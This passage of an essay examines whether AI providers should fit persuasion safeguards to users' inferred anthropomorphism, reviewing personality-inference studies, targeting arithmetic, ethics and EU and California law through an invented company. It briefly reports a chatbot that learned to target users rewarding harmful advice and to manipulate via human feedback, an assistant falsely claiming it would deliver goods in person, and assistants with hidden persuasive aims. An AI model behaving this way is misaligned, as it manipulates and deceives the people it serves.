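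More personal material doesn't guarantee better estimates. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences. None of the models' estimates of Big Five traits correlated above 0.25 with people's own scores. When the researchers repeated the test with one model, its estimates hardly changed, so a company could easily mistake consistency for accuracy.

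Long chat histories may contain more information. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained models to sort users into three categories for each trait. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that accuracy improved with longer histories and reached 61% at best. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Conscientiousness was hard to infer, so success with one trait doesn't imply success with another.

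A trait score inferred from text is an imperfect measure of the trait, which itself predicts susceptibility imperfectly. If the two errors are unrelated, the correlations multiply. Suppose an estimate from friendly conversation correlates at 0.22 with real trait scores, and those scores correlate at 0.2 with susceptibility. The estimate then correlates at only 0.044 with susceptibility, and flagging 100 people finds 11 of the most susceptible, one more than choosing at random. Even if the estimate correlated at 0.44 with real trait scores, the best average that Peters and colleagues achieved, flagging 100 people would find only 13.

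To predict susceptibility, a company would do better to train a model directly on measured belief shifts, since users' messages might reveal trust or uncertainty as well as anthropomorphism. But *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which infers personality-style profiles from chat logs, warns against treating them as reliable for individual users.

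It is easier to detect whether someone is treating a chatbot as a mind at a given moment. Yan and colleagues wrote rules for labeling individual messages, and two trained coders applied them with an agreement of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. An automated version found four of the six messages that both coders had marked, an encouraging result from a very small test.

These labels don't measure a trait. The message "What do you think?" is labelled as treating the assistant as having a mind, although plenty of people type it out of habit. The share of messages with this label rose by 12 percentage points when the researchers described the simulated user as extraverted and by 13 when they described the user as anxious about attachment. A company that flagged people for such messages might therefore be selecting extraverted or anxious users.

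### Four ways to decide who gets protection

The simplest design gives everyone the same protection. Suppose an AI shifts beliefs by 10 points on average, true shifts vary across people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a disclosure halves every shift. Showing the disclosure to everyone prevents 50% of the total belief change. Showing it only to the top tenth on a trait that correlates at 0.2 with susceptibility prevents about 7%, because those people are a small share of the population and shift only slightly more than average.

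Protecting everyone makes sense when the protection burdens users little. Targeting people by trait score makes more sense when the protection is a burden, as a very cold chatbot might be. If anthropomorphism and susceptibility correlate at 0.2, nearly five people receive the protection unnecessarily for each highly susceptible person identified by the score. If the protection helped only the most susceptible people, its benefit to each of them would have to be about five times the burden on each of the others for targeting to be worthwhile.

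Settings that users choose require no inference about them, and Kirk and colleagues note that major providers already let people choose between a warm, friendly tone and a more professional one. But people may not choose what protects them. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, 76% of participants said after a short chat that they would prefer a more humanlike AI. If people who readily see minds in machines prefer warmth especially strongly, such settings would give the warmest AI to the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

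First preferences can also be poor guides to later ones. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Asking users again after a few weeks would make more sense than keeping the setting they chose on the first day.

Safeguards can also respond to what a user does in a conversation, which is more direct evidence of a problem than a personality trait is. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists automated checks for messages in which users seek emotional support, prefer the chatbot to people or attribute human qualities to it. A company could use such checks to decide when to suggest a break or human help, without keeping a profile of the user.

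Some companies already act on signs of distress. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that include automated checks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm. Trained staff review flagged cases and can alert the parents. Human review matters because serious distress is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of such users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if flagged users are shown a helpline number, but not if they are locked out of their accounts.

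The AI's behavior can also trigger a safeguard. For example, an operator that instructs a chatbot to promote a policy can disclose this to every user, whatever their traits.

The remaining design infers a trait and adjusts protection automatically. In the clearest existing example, the inferred characteristic is age. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as how old the account is and when the person is usually active. Accounts it classifies as under 18 get extra protections, including limits on romantic role play.

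Whether or not it is permissible to infer anthropomorphism this way, errors would be harder to correct than errors in estimating age. An adult whom OpenAI's system mistakes for a teenager can verify their age with a selfie. No identity document records a person's tendency to anthropomorphize, and although a company could offer a misclassified user the IDAQ, anyone who wanted the restrictions removed could answer 0 to every question.

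## The ethics and law of fitting safeguards to a person's traits

Fitting safeguards to a person's anthropomorphism would raise ethical and legal problems even if companies could measure the trait perfectly. For example, an invented company called Fernhill runs a general-purpose assistant in Europe and California. Its software estimates from people's chats how readily they see minds in machines, then gives the highest-scoring tenth of users plainer, less affectionate replies. Fernhill hopes to stop these users from relying on the assistant too much, but it doesn't tell them about the change. Rosa, one of these users, has chatted with the assistant most evenings for a year. She notices that it seems colder but doesn't know why.

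### The case for treating people differently

Equal treatment can leave people with unequal risks. Suppose an assistant's bad health advice misleads 2 in 100 ordinary users but 10 in 100 people in a more susceptible group. A mild warning that halves both figures brings them down to 1 and 5, so the susceptible group still faces five times the risk. A compulsory fact-check before every health answer might bring that group's figure down to 1, but it would inconvenience the majority for little benefit. Giving the fact-check only to the susceptible group and the mild warning to everyone else would equalize the risk without that inconvenience.

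Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, discuss Dan Brock's argument that worse-off groups have priority, partly because resources spent on them bring larger improvements and partly because justice demands it when society caused their disadvantage. The argument about improvements carries over to AI if a safeguard helps susceptible people most. The argument about justice fits less well, because Brock has in mind people harmed by poverty or a lack of education, and a person can be inclined to see minds in things without anyone having wronged them.

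Robert Goodin starts from relationships instead. He argues that people are vulnerable to particular others, and that the more your choices affect someone's interests, the greater your duty to protect them. Fernhill controls how its assistant talks, so the duty falls on Fernhill. Goodin thinks it makes no difference how the dependence arose, but Rogers and colleagues side with Eva Kittay, who thinks its origin matters. On Kittay's view, Fernhill plausibly owes Rosa more if it made the assistant affectionate to keep her talking. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, attributes people's growing tendency to see minds in chatbots largely to deliberate design decisions.

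A duty to protect susceptible people supports Fernhill's scheme of scoring personalities only if the score identifies those people, and on current evidence it mostly would not.

### Objections and replies

Consent is the most obvious problem. Rosa typed her messages to get recipes and conversation, and never agreed to a psychological assessment. She is also unlikely to notice one. In Peters and colleagues' experiment, people found a conversation just as pleasant when the chatbot was secretly assessing their personality, so a lack of complaints wouldn't show that users accept being assessed.

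Fernhill could ask for consent with a short message that explains that the assistant adjusts its tone to the way people talk to it, and offers to turn this off. But some of the people Fernhill most wants to protect will opt out. If it profiles them anyway, it needs a justification that doesn't depend on consent, such as an emergency. Thanking a chatbot doesn't indicate an emergency the way a message about suicide does.

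A company could use a list of people who need protection to exploit them. Fernhill's sales team, for example, might find that high scorers pay more for an affectionate assistant. Refusing to compute a score wouldn't remove this danger. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had no vulnerability score, yet it learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. Still, a stored score makes targeting easier, and whoever buys the company gets the score too. Deleting each estimate after the conversation and keeping it away from sales and advertising systems would remove much of the added risk.

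Many adults enjoy a warm assistant and know that it is software, so giving them a cold one for their own good looks paternalistic. Rogers and colleagues argue that protection should support people's ability to decide for themselves wherever possible. Disclosing an assistant's persuasive aim does this by giving Rosa information she can reason with, while a colder tone only takes away something she likes. Fernhill's best reply is that every assistant must have some tone, so it can't avoid choosing one for her. That justifies setting a default, but only one that Rosa can see and reverse.

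Labeling people as vulnerable can also stigmatize them. *Shared decision making in mental health* warns that a rigid label can lead to overprotection and keep people out of research, which leaves less knowledge about how to help them. Fernhill might reply that its label can't embarrass anyone because nobody sees it, but this makes the consent objection worse, since Rosa can't dispute a label she can't see. A better reply draws on John O'Neill's idea, endorsed by Rogers and colleagues, that dependence is less humiliating when everybody recognizes that they share it. A notice saying "Anyone can come to rely on a chatbot" would embarrass nobody, but it works best if everybody gets it.

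The score could also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Suppose one group's idioms raise its estimated scores by half a standard deviation, although its members anthropomorphize no more than anyone else. A cut-off that flags 10% of other people would flag about 22% of that group.

There are reasons to expect errors like this. Clutterbuck and colleagues found that one anthropomorphism questionnaire may not measure the same thing in people with many autistic traits as in other people. More than half of the autistic adults in White and Remington's survey personified objects, but no study shows that this makes them easier for an AI to persuade. Younger adults scored higher than older ones in one of Dacey and Coane's experiments but not in the next. Shevlin also cites a survey across seventy countries in which Arabic speakers were much more skeptical about machine consciousness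 and Southern Europeans were more open to it. If Fernhill used a single cut-off, it might give the cold assistant to more Southern Europeans even if they were no more susceptible.

Fernhill could test its score separately in each group. It would have to compare the score with measured belief shifts, since a score can match questionnaire answers in every group and still fail to identify susceptible people. But to run these tests, Fernhill would need to know who is autistic and where people come from, so checking that the score is fair would require more sensitive data than computing it.

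### Person, situation or product

These objections matter less if the provider can reduce the risk without classifying anyone. Whether it can depends on where the vulnerability comes from. Rogers and colleagues distinguish three sources. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a human body, needs and feelings, and varies with things like age and health. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as losing a home in a flood. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, or from well-meant interventions that make people more vulnerable.

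Naomi Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, gives an example of an intervention that backfires. Miriam, an imaginary 88-year-old who lives alone, has a pill bottle that lights up when her medicine is due and can send reports to her relatives. Because she depends on them, she may feel unable to refuse them access, and then fear they will use the reports to move her into a nursing home. The bottle helps her remember her pills but leaves her feeling more powerless. Fernhill's colder tone could backfire in a similar way if Rosa has nobody else to talk to in the evenings.

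The bioethicist Florencia Luna prefers to describe vulnerability as layers. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that a person can gain or lose layers one at a time, and that relying on a taxonomy alone can become box-ticking. According to *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, layers can come from inside or outside the person, a "trigger" can turn a layer into harm, and some layers have cascading effects. Rosa's layers might include her tendency to anthropomorphize, a recent divorce, and an assistant that tells her it misses her. The divorce could keep her up chatting at night, leaving her too tired to see friends and therefore more reliant on the assistant. An anthropomorphism score would measure only the first of these layers, so it would stay the same if another changed, for example if she remarried.

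Even if anthropomorphism moderates an AI's effect, that effect depends on what the AI does. So it makes sense for Fernhill to start with the product, which it controls, rather than with Rosa's personality or her divorce. If an assistant pursues hidden goals or claims to be hurt when people log off, removing that behavior protects people who score high on anthropomorphism without anyone having to identify them, and it also protects susceptible people who score low.

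Changing the design for everyone is harder to justify when a feature both helps and harms people. Reinecke and colleagues cite experiments in which some humanlike detail in teaching illustrations, such as blood platelets with arms and legs, improved students' learning and motivation. The most humanlike illustrations did no better than the least humanlike, and it is unclear whether these results apply to AI tutors. But if warmth helps many people and harms a few, letting each user control it is better than removing it.

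### Whether seeing a mind in an AI is a mistake

Anyone who designs a safeguard to make people see less of a mind in an AI assumes that they see too much. Reinecke and colleagues accept this assumption. They suggest that humans evolved to over-detect living agents because failing to notice a lion can be fatal, while a false alarm caused by the wind does little harm. They propose a remedy modeled on vaccination for researchers to test. A teacher would explain how language models work and why they sometimes make things up, then show students an AI's analysis of *Hamlet* and point out a scene that Shakespeare never wrote.

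Shevlin is less sure that there is always a mistake to correct, and disputes the common argument that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Shevlin argues that a system can have several correct descriptions at once. We can describe a human brain as neurons firing without concluding that people have no beliefs, so describing a model as predicting words doesn't by itself show that it has none.

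Shevlin also distinguishes "shallow" mental states such as belief and desire, which depend little on a system's inner workings, from "deep" ones such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily processes. On this view, a user who says an assistant believes Paris is in France might be right in a modest sense, but one who says it feels sick is almost certainly wrong. Shevlin sets aside the question of consciousness and so leaves open whether an AI could feel anything.

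Some users worry about a chatbot's feelings as a reader worries about a character in a novel, without claiming that the AI has a mind. Shevlin calls this "ironic" attribution. Fernhill's software would have trouble distinguishing it from sincere belief, and so might Rosa. Shevlin thinks the playful attitude is hard to keep up with companion apps, whose designers often try to undermine it.

Fernhill can avoid most of this dispute by correcting narrower mistakes. Shevlin describes a Claude model that ran a vending machine business at Anthropic and said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Correcting that doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Neither does warning people about a hidden persuasive aim, because having a mind wouldn't make an AI trustworthy.

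Trying to correct people's view of AI minds could backfire. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took less of its advice. If attributing feeling to it made them cautious, convincing them that it feels nothing would make them defer to it more. The result is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether a less humanlike assistant is safer rather than assume it.

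### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act bans two relevant practices. One is using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting behavior. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

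The AI Act's exploitation ban does not list personality as a vulnerability, and according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it protects only groups defined by the vulnerabilities it lists. It leaves out loneliness, for example, because anyone can be lonely, and it presumably leaves out anthropomorphism for the same reason. The manipulation ban can still apply when a manipulative technique takes advantage of such a weakness. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

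A company could still break the exploitation ban by using anthropomorphism scores. For instance, if it used high scores to find and exploit children, it would arguably be exploiting a vulnerability due to age.

For persuasion, the requirement of significant harm matters most. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses humanlike features to make people emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behavior. A humanlike, engaging app that is unlikely to cause serious harm is not covered. A ten-point shift in a person's view of rent control presumably wouldn't count as significant harm. But good intentions alone don't exempt a company from the manipulation ban, which can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

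In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but nothing about personality. The new bans take effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which might help Fernhill check its error rates for different groups. The Act's transparency duties apply from August 2, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. They include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

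The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a bigger obstacle for Fernhill. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behavior, and scoring someone's anthropomorphism fits that definition. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and tells people how it uses their data. People have a right to object if the basis is a legitimate interest. A stricter rule covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Locking someone out of an account might be such a decision, but a change of tone probably wouldn't be.

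Personality is also missing from the GDPR's special categories of sensitive data, which include health, religion and political opinions. But chats often reveal such information, and the Court of Justice has held that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal it only indirectly. If Fernhill's score draws on messages about depression, the company would probably need explicit consent. The EU's rule for online political advertising is stricter and always requires explicit consent to target people using their personal data. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

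California's SB 243 instead defines the products it covers by their humanlike cues. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that a companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs, including by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship. Chatbots that only handle customer service are exempt. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. That disclosure does little for Rosa, who already knows her assistant is software.

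*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) singles out minors by requiring operators to remind users they know to be under 18, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers dropped the three-hour reminders for other users, and some supporters withdrew after this and other changes. New York's law requires such reminders for users of all ages.

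California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's companion chatbots. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought the vetoed bill might in effect ban children from using conversational bots. A bill to amend SB 243 was waiting for the Assembly Appropriations Committee in early July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

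### Judging Fernhill

Fernhill is trying to protect its users, but its secrecy is hard to defend. In Jacobs's account, influence is acceptable persuasion only if people know that someone is influencing them and how, keep their options open, and are helped toward their own goals. Fernhill's users don't know, so Jacobs would call the change manipulation, which she considers always wrong. That may be too strict for a change of tone, since companies often adjust an assistant's style without explaining why. But this case is worse because Fernhill singled Rosa out based on a judgment about her psychology that she can't see or challenge.

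The AI Act probably wouldn't stop Fernhill, because its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include personality traits and a plainer tone is unlikely to cause significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is also unlikely to cause such harm. The GDPR probably would stop it, because Fernhill profiles people without telling them. SB 243 neither requires nor forbids the change, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion chatbot under that law.

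Now suppose Fernhill uses the same score to make its assistant more affectionate just before high scorers have to renew their subscriptions. This is clearly exploitative, but the exploitation ban still wouldn't apply, and a few months of unwanted fees may not count as the significant harm that the manipulation ban requires. EU consumer law has no such requirement, so regulators might find it easier to use.

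Fernhill would do better to first remove any hidden aims or claims to miss people from the assistant that everybody gets. It could then offer all users a choice of tone and explain why some might prefer a plainer one. If it still wanted to adjust the tone using a score, it should ask permission, let people switch the adjustment off, and delete the scores after use. Before using scores this way, it should run a randomized test with volunteers to see whether a plainer tone reduces harm among high scorers. If it doesn't, Fernhill has no reason to compute the score.
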